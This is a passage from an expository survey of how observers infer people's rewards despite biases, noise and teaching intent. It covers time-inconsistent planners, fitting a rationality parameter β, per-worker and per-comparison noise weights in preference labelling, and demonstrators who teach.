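Alice is Naive. She sets off for the café by the short route, but at the last turn before D2 she now prefers the donut, so she eats it. Beth has the same tastes but is Sophisticated. She foresees that the short route would end at D2, which is worth only 1.67 from her starting point, so she takes the long route and reaches the café.

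Under the plain Boltzmann model, the observer has to attribute Alice's walk to noise. If she wanted a donut, D1 was closer, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept going. If he allows for Naive planning with k = 1, he can infer that she values the café between 1.6 and 2 times as much as a donut. Below that range she would have gone to D1, and above it she would have walked past D2. Beth's detour narrows the range to between 1.8 and 2. The observer doesn't know k either, and with k = 2 Alice's range becomes 1.67 to 2.33. Evans and colleagues therefore jointly inferred the person's utilities, k, type of planning, beliefs and amount of noise.

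They also gave their model three of one person's lunch choices. She went to the donut shop twice and once took the long way to the café. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. A version of the model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the trip to the café as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three choices, 54% thought she preferred the café.

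These two similar numbers measure different things, since one is a single observer's confidence and the other is a share of people who each gave one answer. The 54% has a reported margin of error of 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. The result still counts against the rule that people want most whatever they choose most, because nearly all judges using that rule would have answered "donuts".

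### Wanting noodles from a closed shop

The same person might instead have taken the long way because it leads past a noodle shop. Perhaps she wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. To allow for this, Evans and colleagues modeled the person as assigning a probability to each possible state of the world, and averaged the value of each action over those probabilities.

How strongly the trip suggests that she prefers noodles depends on how likely she thought the shop was to be open. Suppose her favourite meal has a reward of 3 and the other a reward of 1, and she would eat at the café if she found the noodle shop closed. Let q be her probability that the shop is open. If we ignore the extra walking and set β = 1, seeing her set off for the noodle shop multiplies the odds that she prefers noodles by exp(2q). Starting from even odds, they rise to about 6 to 1 if she was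 90% sure that the shop was open. If she knew that it was closed, they stay even, because she would eat at the café whichever way she went.

In two further experiments, Evans and colleagues asked people to explain walks like Alice's and Beth's. One group of 120 knew that the walker had accurate information and had already seen her choose the café twice. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Another 71 people, who had neither piece of information and wrote their own explanations, more often mentioned a false belief, such as not knowing that D1 was open, or a simple preference, such as liking D2 better. The model and these 71 people agreed on the three most plausible explanations for each walk. Temptation ranked lower for the model because it explains the walk only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, as in the calculation for Alice.

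### People who misjudge their controls

A child steering a toy boat towards herself often turns it the wrong way, because its left is her right. An observer who assumes that she understands the controls will conclude that she wanted to hit the reeds. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, modelled this kind of mistake. They used the soft Q-values of maximum causal entropy, but averaged over the next states that the person expects instead of those that actually follow:

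Q(s, a) = average, over the states s′ that she expects, of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′) ]

The model assumes that a person's actions are nearly optimal for the world as she imagines it. It therefore treats a consistent steering error as evidence of her beliefs, and only irregular errors as noise.

The observer now has to infer both the person's reward function and her beliefs about the controls. Reddy and colleagues first gave the person tasks with known goals, fitted her beliefs to her actions, and then used those beliefs to infer her goals in new tasks. One known goal isn't enough, because if she was told to reach a particular square, an observer could explain anything she did by supposing that she expects every button to take her straight there. With several known goals, the same set of beliefs has to explain her attempts at all of them.

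Reddy and colleagues tested this on simulated people in a 7-by-7 grid where the buttons didn't do what the people expected. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards, but it succeeded when it used beliefs fitted on tasks with known goals. A method that inferred rewards and beliefs together, without those tasks, did better than chance but much worse than fitting the beliefs first.

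They then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The physics fitted to their play ran slower than the real game. A program then worked out where each player expected the craft to go and fired whichever thrusters would bring it closest to that point. With this help, players landed successfully much more often. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

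This is evidence that the fitted physics is useful, but not that the players believed it. Someone who knows exactly how fast the craft falls but reacts late would play similarly. The program also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which might help any beginner. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real one takes too much effort. Since everyone was told where to land, the study didn't test whether the fitted beliefs help to infer what real people want.

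### Biases as changes to the Bellman update

Models of single biases are hard to compare when each has its own mathematics. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, put eight of them into a common form. They started from the Bellman update, the standard calculation for finding an optimal policy:

new V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′) ]

V(s) is the current estimate of how much reward a person can still collect from state s. Each update calculates, for every action, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states the action might lead to, and sets V(s) to the highest result. Repeating the update for every state until the values stop changing gives the values for a person who chooses perfectly. Changing one part of the update gives the values for a biased person.

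| Part of the update | Bias | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Boltzmann noise | Average over actions, weighted by exp(β × value) |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Raise each probability to the power n, then rescale |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Multiply each probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome), then rescale |
| Reward | Loss aversion ("prospect bias") | Count a gain r as log(1 + r) and a loss of the same size as −c × log(1 + r) |
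| Sum of present and future | Caring mainly about the best moment | Replace most of the sum with a maximum |
| Discount | Short-sightedness | Lower γ |
| Discount | Short planning horizon | Stop after h updates |
| Discount | Hyperbolic discounting | Replace the bracket with (r + V)/(1 + kV) |

The commuter's bus had an even chance of being worth 5 or 0, but if she is an optimist with ω = 1, she treats the outcome worth 5 as 99% likely.

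The common form has a drawback in the last row. For a single reward R that lies d steps ahead, repeating that update gives R/(1 + kRd), a hyperbola like the one Evans and colleagues used. But the more attractive of two such rewards is always the one with the smaller 1/R + kd, and adding 30 days to both delays can't change the order. This version can therefore represent impatience, but it can't describe someone like Alice, who abandons a plan.

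### How a bias can reveal more than perfect choice

Chan and colleagues used their framework to measure how much an observer can learn from each kind of person if he knows her bias exactly. They generated 20 random MDPs with 10 states and two actions each. Three states carried a reward with four possible levels, giving 64 candidate reward functions. They simulated a person with each bias at various strengths, recorded 3, 15 or 30 of her actions, and applied Bayes' rule. They then computed log loss, the average of −log(posterior probability of the true reward function), where lower is better. An observer who learns nothing scores log 64, or 4.16.

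With 30 actions, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the observer learned more than from a perfect chooser. Optimism with ω = 3.16 did best, followed by illusion of control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise with β = 10. An n this low is actually the opposite of an illusion of control, because the person thinks her actions hardly affect what happens. Chan and colleagues picked the best strength of each bias after seeing the results, and many other strengths made inference worse, so a typical person's bias may not help.

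Biased choices can reveal more about a person's reward function than perfect choices, which often look the same under different reward functions. Chan and colleagues show this in a 5-by-5 grid with holes in the ice, a large reward worth 4 and a smaller one worth either 1 or 0. A perfect planner goes round a hole to the large reward in both cases, so an observer can't infer the smaller reward's value from her path. Someone who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth 0. Her path is worse for her, but an observer can use it to tell which value the smaller reward has.

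Noise can help for the same reason. Suppose one option is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 2. A perfect chooser always takes the second option, so an observer can't tell which value it has. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 88% if it is worth 2, so the rate of her mistakes indicates its value. Chan and colleagues proved that with enough possible values this advantage has no upper limit. Their proof assumes the observer knows her exact choice probabilities, which would take a great many choices to estimate. He must also know β, which he can't infer from her choices alone.

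They also simulated a driver trying to merge into a lane between two other cars. The driver's reward function gave keeping up speed one of four possible weights, and the driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. The table also shows a second method, which finds a single best reward function instead of a posterior.

| Measure | Driver plans 3 steps ahead | Driver plans 5 steps ahead | Driver plans 7 steps ahead |
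|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.690 | 0.824 | 1.383 |
| Information gained | 0.696 | 0.562 | 0.004 |
| Second method: similarity of fitted to true reward | 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.350 |
| Second method: return from using the fitted reward | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.856 |

A similarity of 1 means the fitted weights have the same proportions as the true ones, and a return of 1 is the best possible. With a horizon of 7, the driver merged in much the same way whatever the weight on speed, so the observer learned almost nothing. With a horizon of 3 or 5, the driver merged if the weight was low but overtook by leaving the road if it was high. The information gained is consistent with counting how many of the four weights lead to overtaking. Seeing what the driver does gives log 2, or 0.69, nats if two of them do, and 0.56 if only one does.

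The second method started its search from the true weights, so an observer who doesn't know them should expect worse results. The driver who reveals the most does so by driving off the road, which limits the appeal of Chan and colleagues' suggestion that people could learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

### Mistaking a bias for noise

All of these gains require the observer to know the bias. When Chan and colleagues' observer instead assumed a Boltzmann chooser with β = 10, its inferences from biased people could be worse than the prior, in which case it would have done better to ignore the behaviour. The harm from the wrong model was much larger than the differences between biases, and it was also large in the driving task.

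For example, suppose a short-sighted woman takes a reward of 1 nearby because she can't see a reward of 4 further away. An observer assigns 50% probability to the true rewards and 50% to an alternative in which the distant reward is worth 0. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 10, someone who knew about the reward of 4 would pass it up only about once in ten trillion times. After seeing this one choice, the observer therefore lowers the probability of the true rewards from 50% to about one in ten trillion. With β = 0.1, it would fall only to 45%, which is a reason to fit β to the person instead of fixing it at a high value.

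In many cases, Chan and colleagues found that an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. Suppose the distant reward in the example is six steps away and the woman looks three steps ahead. An observer who thinks she looks four or five steps ahead still concludes, correctly, that her choice is no evidence about the distant reward. Even an observer who confused two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon, did significantly better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise.

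Every person in these experiments was simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that experimenters can't choose a volunteer's biases, since real people have a mixture of them, including some that nobody has discovered yet. Nor can experimenters look up her true reward function to check the answer. They could ask her what she wants, but her report may also be biased, and they would need assumptions about those biases to interpret it. The results therefore show what an observer could learn from someone whose bias follows a known formula, but not whether any of these formulas describes a real person well enough to bring the benefit.

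### Foresight that changes with the situation

People may look further ahead in some situations than in others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, modeled this and fitted the model to recordings from two tasks, in which 52 people guided a pedestrian across a road and 47 people overtook cars on a simulated highway. The model contains several policies that share one reward function but sum it over different numbers of steps, from 2 to 10 for pedestrians and from 12 to 24 for drivers. Each policy uses a learned estimate for later steps. A separate network weights the policies based on the current state.

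On episodes not used for fitting, the new model's most likely action matched the person's 64.7% of the time in the pedestrian task, compared with 54.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. On the highway, the rates were 71.8% and 62.9%. The new model lets foresight vary from moment to moment, and fixing it for a whole episode lowered the match to 61.7% in the pedestrian task and 67.5% on the highway. Copying people's actions without a reward function did best, at 68.9% and 79.4%.

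The better human model hardly changed the inferred rewards. Their correlation with the standard method's rewards was about 0.75 in the pedestrian task and 0.86 on the highway, close to the correlation between repeated runs of a single method. The extra accuracy came from the model of planning, so a method can predict people better without reaching a different conclusion about what they want. The participants were real people whose true rewards are unknown, so nobody can say which reward function was more accurate.

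Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred foresight with questionnaire answers. More anxious pedestrians varied their foresight less, but this link was no longer significant after controlling for how well they played. On the highway, more impulsive drivers increased their foresight more when a car was close ahead, but this measure had a reliability of only 0.17 to 0.28 when Kim and colleagues retrained the model. The inferred foresight may reflect something about how people plan, but it is too early to treat it as a measure of planning.

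### A person still learning what she likes

In all of these models, the person already knows her own tastes. But a new subscriber to a film service may try several genres before she finds that she likes thrillers best, and an observer who treats her early choices as settled will misread them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can prove about such a person's reward function from her choices alone.

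The answer depends on how she learns. Suppose we know only that she is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find her favourite by predicting that it is whatever she chose last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who follows this rule loses at most 1 more in total than she does.

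But he can't learn anything else for certain. Suppose she watches a thriller every night from the start. She may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or she may like all genres equally. In either case she makes the same choices and has no regret, so no method can tell the two cases apart, however long he watches.

Now suppose she chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using her current estimate of each option's reward, and her estimates approach the truth. The observer can count how often she picks each option and take logarithms. If she has watched 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 romances, then with β = 1 the observer infers that thrillers are worth 0.69 more to her than comedies, and comedies 1.10 more than romances. Her early experiments distort the counts, but the distortion shrinks over time. If the total error in her estimates grows with the square root of the number of evenings,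 the average error after 10,000 evenings is a tenth of what it was after 100. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the observer's average error then shrinks too, as long as she keeps trying every option often enough.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect, but here the person improves with practice. Once a learner chooses perfectly, her choices reveal only her favourite option, whereas continued Boltzmann mistakes also reveal how much she likes the others. This benefit again depends on the formula being right and on knowing β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their Boltzmann learner does not describe people with limited minds well, because her estimates must eventually become exact. They tested none of this on people. According to them, the closest earlier work, from 2019, had a robot assist someone who was learning which of several repeated options gave the highest reward,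 but it didn't try to infer her reward function.

The model also assumes that her taste is fixed from the start and that she only has to discover it. Someone who comes to like jazz because she has listened to a lot of it has no fixed reward function for her estimates to approach.

### Who decides what counts as a bias

For each of these models, a designer must decide which part of the person's behaviour is error. This decision is easiest to defend for false beliefs, because they can be checked against facts such as whether the noodle shop is open. An observer who suspects that a walker doesn't know about D1 can tell her about it and see where she goes the next day.

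For temptation, the best evidence comes from the person herself. Beth walks further to keep away from the donuts, and a smoker may say that he wishes he could stop. Both are signs that the person doesn't endorse what they would do in the moment. Alice gives no such sign. She planned to eat at the café but ate a donut, and it isn't obvious why her plan should count for more than what she ate. Evans and colleagues use neither as the standard and instead define her preference by undiscounted utility. This gives a pleasure in 30 years as much weight as one tonight, which few people would endorse.

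Their other standard was the opinion of human judges, and they listed finding an alternative as a priority for later work. The judges may have relied on the common assumption that a donut is a temptation and a vegetarian lunch is what someone really wants. Swapping the two signs would show how much of the judges' inference came from the route and how much from assumptions about the food.

Two disciplines classify impatience differently. Chan and colleagues treat a discount factor below the environment's as a bias. Economists, as Rawat and Rust describe their work, try to infer the discount factor along with the reward function and the person's beliefs. Under this approach, someone who cares little about next year has impatient preferences, and a machine that serves her should be impatient on her behalf.

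Loss aversion is the hardest case because, as Chan and colleagues point out, their version of it is equivalent to perfect planning with a different reward function. Suppose a woman refuses an even bet to win $10 or lose $9. If her true reward is the money and she overweights losses, a robot should correct for her bias and take the bet for her, but if losing $9 really is that unpleasant to her, it should refuse. As with the cake on display, watching more of her choices can't show which explanation is right.

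## Estimating how rational a person is

To correct for a specific bias, a designer has to know which bias the person has. A less ambitious approach is to keep the Boltzmann formula and measure how noisy the person's choices are. Designers often skip this measurement and assume one fixed noise level for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how much this harms reward learning.

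### Measuring β with a borrowed goal

Choices alone can't separate β from the scale of reward, so Ghosal and colleagues give the person a goal by telling her what each outcome is worth. This leaves β as the only unknown. They then record what she does and take the β that makes her behaviour most probable.

Say an experimenter announces that fruit earns two points and cake one, and a player takes fruit 15 times out of 20. The best-fitting β satisfies exp(β) = 15/5, so it is 1.1. In general, the fitted β is the one at which the formula predicts the average reward she actually earned. (Twenty choices like this measure β only roughly, and anything from about 0.1 to 2.1 would be consistent with them.)

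In the experiments, the person gave five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions, and the robot then inferred an unknown reward function from five more. Calibration therefore took four times as much feedback as inference, though a robot could reuse the result in later tasks. The method also assumes that people adopt the announced goal, and that they are as careful with points as with things they really want. Ghosal and colleagues accept that calibration may be difficult in some settings, and note that one could instead fit β to feedback about an unknown reward function by averaging over the candidate reward functions. That works only if something else fixes the scale of reward, as in their experiments, where every candidate had the same overall size.

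### Why a low guess is safer

Suppose a woman values fruit 1 point above cake and has a true β of 1, so she takes fruit 73% of the time. An observer thinks she is equally likely to have this preference or the reverse, then sees her make one choice. The table shows the probability he then assigns to her true preference, and his average log loss, for three assumed values of β.

| Assumed β | Probability of the truth if she takes fruit | Probability of the truth if she slips and takes cake | Average log loss |
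|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 48% | 0.67 |
| 1 (correct) | 73% | 27% | 0.58 |
| 10 | 99.9955% | 0.0045% | 2.69 |

An observer who ignored the choice would score 0.69. If he guesses β ten times too low, he wastes most of the information in the choice but still does slightly better than that. If he guesses ten times too high, he does far worse than if he had ignored the choice, and nearly all of the loss comes from the 27% of cases when she makes a mistake. The low guess is also easier to correct. With β = 0.1 he needs ten times as many choices to become equally sure, whereas with β = 10 he is so sure after one choice that he has little reason to ask for another.

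Ghosal and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of her true reward function falls at least exponentially as the assumed β rises. A low β can also do harm, even when the person chooses perfectly. Ghosal and colleagues argue that it can't, because her true reward function always remains a best fit, but their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which differs between reward functions. For example, a perfect chooser who values fruit 1 point above cake always takes the fruit. With an assumed β of 1, that choice has a probability of 73% under her true reward function and 88% under a rival that values fruit 2 points above cake, so the rival fits better.

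Exaggerating her preference in this way doesn't change which snack a robot should bring her. Similarly, in the simulations, when the robot assumed too low a β, its behaviour was hardly worse, but the reward values it inferred were less accurate.

### Results on a coloured grid

The simulated people moved through a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, with each colour worth a different amount. The robot had 1,000 candidate reward functions to choose from. Ghosal and colleagues measured regret on a scale where 0 means the robot behaves as well as possible and 1 means it does no better than moving at random.

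When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann formula, the fitted β differed from the true β by only about 0.05 on average. A robot that used the fitted β did about as well as one that knew the true value, whether it learned from demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops. A robot that assumed β = 1 did much worse when the feedback was very noisy. Because the simulated people were built to follow the formula, the result shows mainly that a little calibration is enough when the formula is right.

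### Choosing the question

A robot that can decide what to ask uses β twice, once to pick a question and again to interpret the answer. Suppose it wants to know if its owner minds it driving on the rug. It can ask for a demonstration, in which the right path has 3 more reward than the wrong one, or for a comparison between two paths whose rewards differ by 1. If β is 1 for both, she would choose the right path 95% of the time in the demonstration and 73% of the time in the comparison, so the robot should ask for a demonstration. But if the controls are awkward, her β might be 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. Her demonstration would then be right only 57% of the time, and her comparison almost always. A robot that assumed β was 1 for both would still ask for the demonstration and be 95% confident in the answer.

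Ghosal and colleagues simulated these same values of β, with emergency stops at 1. Using the correct β to choose questions mattered a lot, because the default of 1 made comparisons look much less useful than they were. This limits the advice to guess low, since the harm here came from underestimating how well people compare. In another simulation, the robot assumed β = 10 while the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. Using the correct β to interpret the answers mattered more here, because the robot mostly asked for demonstrations anyway and then overestimated their reliability.

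The best kind of feedback to ask for depends on β, even when a person is equally rational in every kind. A demonstration lets her choose from every option, so with a high β she can show the robot which of many things she cares about, but with a low β she will probably choose something uninformative. A comparison leaves out the uninformative options, but the robot may ask about a rug when she only cares about the vase. In one worked example, comparisons were more informative below a β of about 1 and demonstrations were more informative above it. Ghosal and colleagues therefore reject the common rule of starting with demonstrations and fine-tuning with comparisons.

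The choice of which teacher to ask also depends on β. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a less rational teacher can be more informative than a more rational one, for the same reason that noise could help Chan and colleagues' observer.

Ghosal and colleagues also tried their method on seven people aged 21 to 58, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five announced reward functions. To make demonstrations hard, they ran the grid at six steps a second and had the player's marker keep sliding whenever the player didn't press a key. Comparisons had no time limit. The robot fitted β on four of the reward functions and then inferred the fifth. Compared with assuming β = 1, fitting improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people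 answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the robot chose between the two kinds of question (p = 0.0001). With five trials from each of only seven people, these p-values are little evidence about people in general, but the study does show that the method can work on real human mistakes rather than programmed ones.

### Can a fitted β stand in for a bias?

Ghosal and colleagues claim, more boldly, that a Boltzmann model with a fitted β can approximate many systematic biases. This seems to contradict Chan and colleagues, who found that an observer assuming β = 10 could do worse than if it had ignored biased people altogether. But someone who regularly misses distant rewards has a β far below 10 when judged by what she earns, so the observer greatly overestimated how rational she was. In the coloured grid, raising the assumed β from 1 to 5 for short-sighted people made the robot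 perform worse, and lowering it to 0.5 brought the robot's performance closer to that of the robot using the fitted β. Some of the harm that seemed to come from ignoring a bias may therefore have come from assuming too high a β.

The evidence that fitting β helps is mixed. Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrations from people with one of three biases, adding Boltzmann noise with β = 1. Fitting β helped with short-sightedness and with caring mainly about the best moment. It didn't help with optimism, even though Chan and colleagues had found optimism especially informative for an observer who knows about it. For people who were both short-sighted and focused on the best moment, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for a robot that knew the exact biases, with standard errors of about 0.1. Fitting β also made little difference when the robot learned from short-sighted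 people's emergency stops.

Ghosal and colleagues looked into why fitting sometimes fails. For optimists, the best-fitting β varied more between reward functions, so a value from calibration was less useful in a new task. Under extreme optimism or pessimism, no reward function combined with Boltzmann noise came close to the person's behaviour. Under extreme short-sightedness, the Boltzmann model fitted the behaviour well, but about equally well with every reward function, so the robot couldn't infer which one was true.

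Fitting β does not correct for a bias toward one option, such as that of the woman at the snack counter. She prefers fruit, but the sight of cake adds 2 to its pull. To calibrate her β, an experimenter makes fruit worth one point more in half of the trials and cake worth one point more in the other half. She takes the higher-scoring snack 27% of the time when it is fruit and 95% of the time when it is cake, or 61% overall, which gives a fitted β of 0.45. The observer then uses this value to interpret her choices of seven cakes and three fruits.

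| Human model | Odds after ten choices |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 55 to 1 for cake |
| Boltzmann, fitted β = 0.45 | 6 to 1 for cake |
| Visible cake pulls harder | 29 to 1 for fruit |

Fitting β has made the observer less sure of the wrong answer, but he still favors it, and more data make him confident in it again. If she keeps the same habits and takes cake on 73 days out of 100, the odds for cake reach about a billion to one. Fitting β means treating every error as noise, so it can correct overconfidence, but an error that always points the same way still ends up in the inferred reward.

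### A β for each person

Platforms that hire people to label data often check them with questions whose answers are already known, which is a form of calibration. Such questions cost money, and sometimes nobody has the answers. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata et al., 2024) showed that if everyone is assumed to share the same reward function, the ratios between people's β values can be found from their choices alone. If one annotator picks the better answer 90% of the time and another 70%, in pairs with the same gap in quality, their log odds are 2.20 and 0.85. The first annotator's β is therefore 2.6 times as large, whatever the size of the gap.

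Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, gave every worker a β between −1 and 1 and estimated it together with the rewards. Their algorithm alternates between two steps. It first estimates each worker's β, which is higher when the worker's answers agree more with the current reward estimates. It then re-estimates the rewards, giving more weight to the workers it has found reliable. Random clickers end up with a β near 0, so their answers hardly affect the estimated rewards. Workers who consistently give the wrong answer get a negative β, so the algorithm reverses their answers.

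Estimating a separate β for each worker helped only slightly on real data. In about 250,000 judgments of which of two faces was older, the inferred ranking ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, against 79.0% when every worker had the same β. For the difficulty of reading passages, the figures were 69.6% and 68.0%, and a method from 2013 reached 70.0%. The providers of the face data had already removed workers who failed test questions, which left less room for improvement. Shejole and colleagues then added artificial spammers until they made up 44% of workers. Methods that estimated each worker's reliability kept most of their accuracy, while the standard method with a single β lost a substantial part of its accuracy.

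Faces have true ages, so a worker who disagrees with everyone else about them is probably wrong. In matters of taste, however, assuming that all annotators share a reward function can do harm. If most annotators like long answers and a few consistently prefer short ones, the algorithm gives those few a negative β, as if they were choosing the worse answer on purpose, and counts their votes for short answers as votes for long ones.

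*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) treats the same kind of disagreement as a difference in preference. It describes LoRe, a method that learns a few basic reward functions and gives each annotator individual weights on them. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) allows for both explanations, with rewards that depend on an annotator's values and a separate noise level for each group of values. A designer who has only the comparisons must still decide how much disagreement to attribute to noise.

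Estimating β for one person without a group to compare her with requires other information. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) jointly estimates a decision-maker's utility function and the size of her random errors from pairwise choices, using what the analyst already knows about her preferences.

An error in β matters most when a machine weighs one person's interests against another's. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) studies a planner that does this. The planner fits the product of β and reward for each person, then divides by an estimate of β to recover the rewards. If that estimate is 20% too low, everything appears to matter 25% more to the person than it really does. The paper bounds the resulting error, provided the estimate of β is accurate enough and people are at least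 somewhat rational.

### A β for each state

A person's reliability also varies with what she is doing. Lerner's model, in which β depends on the state, gives a trajectory the probability

P(ξ) ∝ exp( Σ β(s) × r(s) )

where the sum runs over the states along the way. Lerner builds both β(s) and r(s) as weighted sums of the same features, such as speed and distance from other cars. If an observer swaps the two lists of weights, every probability stays the same, which is why Lerner needs several drivers who share a goal. The list that is the same for all of them is then the one for reward.

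The only evidence so far is one preliminary test, in which inference recovered the weights of simulated agents in a small grid world. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* reports that this seemed to work well but gives no systematic results. The formula also represents carelessness oddly, because a low β shrinks the reward of a state. It therefore treats a driver who is clumsy at roundabouts the same as one who doesn't mind what happens there.

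### A β for each comparison

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) sets β separately for every comparison an annotator makes. One example is the Linda problem, a classic from psychology. People read that Linda studied philosophy and cares about discrimination, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second answer, which can't be more likely than the first.

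A language model acts as the judge of bias. It reads the question, the two answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is the threshold at which a comparison starts to lose influence and k sets how sharply it does so. In the larger of two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A choice with D = 0.3 therefore gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05, so the formula works almost like a filter. If three annotators fall for the Linda problem and one doesn't, the three together can have less influence than the one.

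The judge has to rate the choice, not just the question. Someone who gets the Linda problem right has given especially useful feedback, and a low β for every comparison involving Linda would discount it. When Horter and colleagues let β depend only on the question, the benefit disappeared.

They tested the method on two sets of questions designed to trigger biases, one with 205 questions and one with about 29,000. They created the biased feedback themselves by marking the biased answer as preferred in a chosen share of comparisons, such as three out of four. They fitted a reward function to these labels, trained a language model on it, and counted how often the model chose the correct answer. Before this training, the model scored 42.4% on the larger set.

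| Biased labels per unbiased label | Correct answers, β fixed at 1 | Correct answers, β set for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels for every unbiased one, fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did about as badly as 1. As in the snack counter example, a single β can't remove errors that mostly point the same way. Setting β for each comparison works because the judge identifies which answer is the biased one, and that information isn't in the labels.

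The method's benefit therefore depends on the judge's accuracy. In the larger experiment, the judge identified the more biased answer in 82% of pairs. Compared with a fixed β, the method raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four types on which it was close to guessing. Horter and colleagues write that the system had no privileged information about the biases, but they used 20 labelled examples of each type to reverse the judge's verdicts where it was consistently wrong, and chose k and θ using labelled data. They didn't test the method on biased feedback from real annotators, whose mistakes may be harder to recognise than an answer picked for being biased. On the smaller set, which had only 21 test questions, the method clearly beat the fixed values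 of β, but its improvement over the untrained model wasn't statistically significant.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences is paternalistic, but they say they do so only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. This is convincing for the Linda problem, which has a correct answer by the rules of probability, but less so for the sunk cost fallacy, which they also include. Someone who finishes a dull book because she paid for it may be making a mistake, or she may like to finish what she starts.

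## Literal and pedagogic models of a demonstrator

A literal human acts only to get reward, while a pedagogic human also acts to teach an observer what the reward is. Someone who knows that a robot is learning from her may depart from the best action on purpose, to make her goal clearer. A Boltzmann model with a low β attributes all such departures to carelessness. A designer who doesn't know which kind of human the robot will learn from has to decide which wrong assumption would do less harm.

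### Showing a task and doing it

A cook who makes chicken for dinner washes her hands and moves on. If she is teaching a beginner, she may wash them slowly and in full view, so that he learns to keep raw meat away from other food. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, use this example to introduce a formula for teaching by demonstration:

P(demonstration | R) ∝ P(R | demonstration)^α

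The probability on the right is the posterior of an observer who assumes that the teacher is only doing the task, with Boltzmann noise. The teacher therefore favours demonstrations that would lead this observer to infer the true reward function R, and α sets how strongly she favours them. The same idea explains how people choose examples of a concept. To teach "even numbers", a teacher would choose the list "2, 18, 202" over "2, 2, 2". The two lists are equally likely as random draws of even numbers, but a beginner who sees "2, 2, 2" will probably think that the concept is "the number 2".

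To see whether people teach like this, Ho and colleagues asked 60 online participants to move to one of three goals on a small grid. They paid one group for reaching the goal and the other for how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Two of the goals had a route that was less easily confused with a route to another goal. The second group took it on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the first. For the third goal, the formula predicted no difference, yet the second group swerved more often, apparently to signal something that the formula leaves out.

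Another 60 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles to a goal worth 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. Participants who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were also teaching it walked over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and looped back and forth. They returned to a square 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the other group. The two groups earned about the same number of points.

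A standard algorithm that assumes a literal human learned the reward function better from the showing group than from the doing group. A robot can therefore benefit from teaching even if its algorithm does not model the human as a teacher.

### Why a robot's assumption can give people a reason to break it

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes reward inference as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Both get more reward if the robot finds out what the human wants, so she has an incentive to teach and the robot has an incentive to learn without being told to.

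In their worked example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each.

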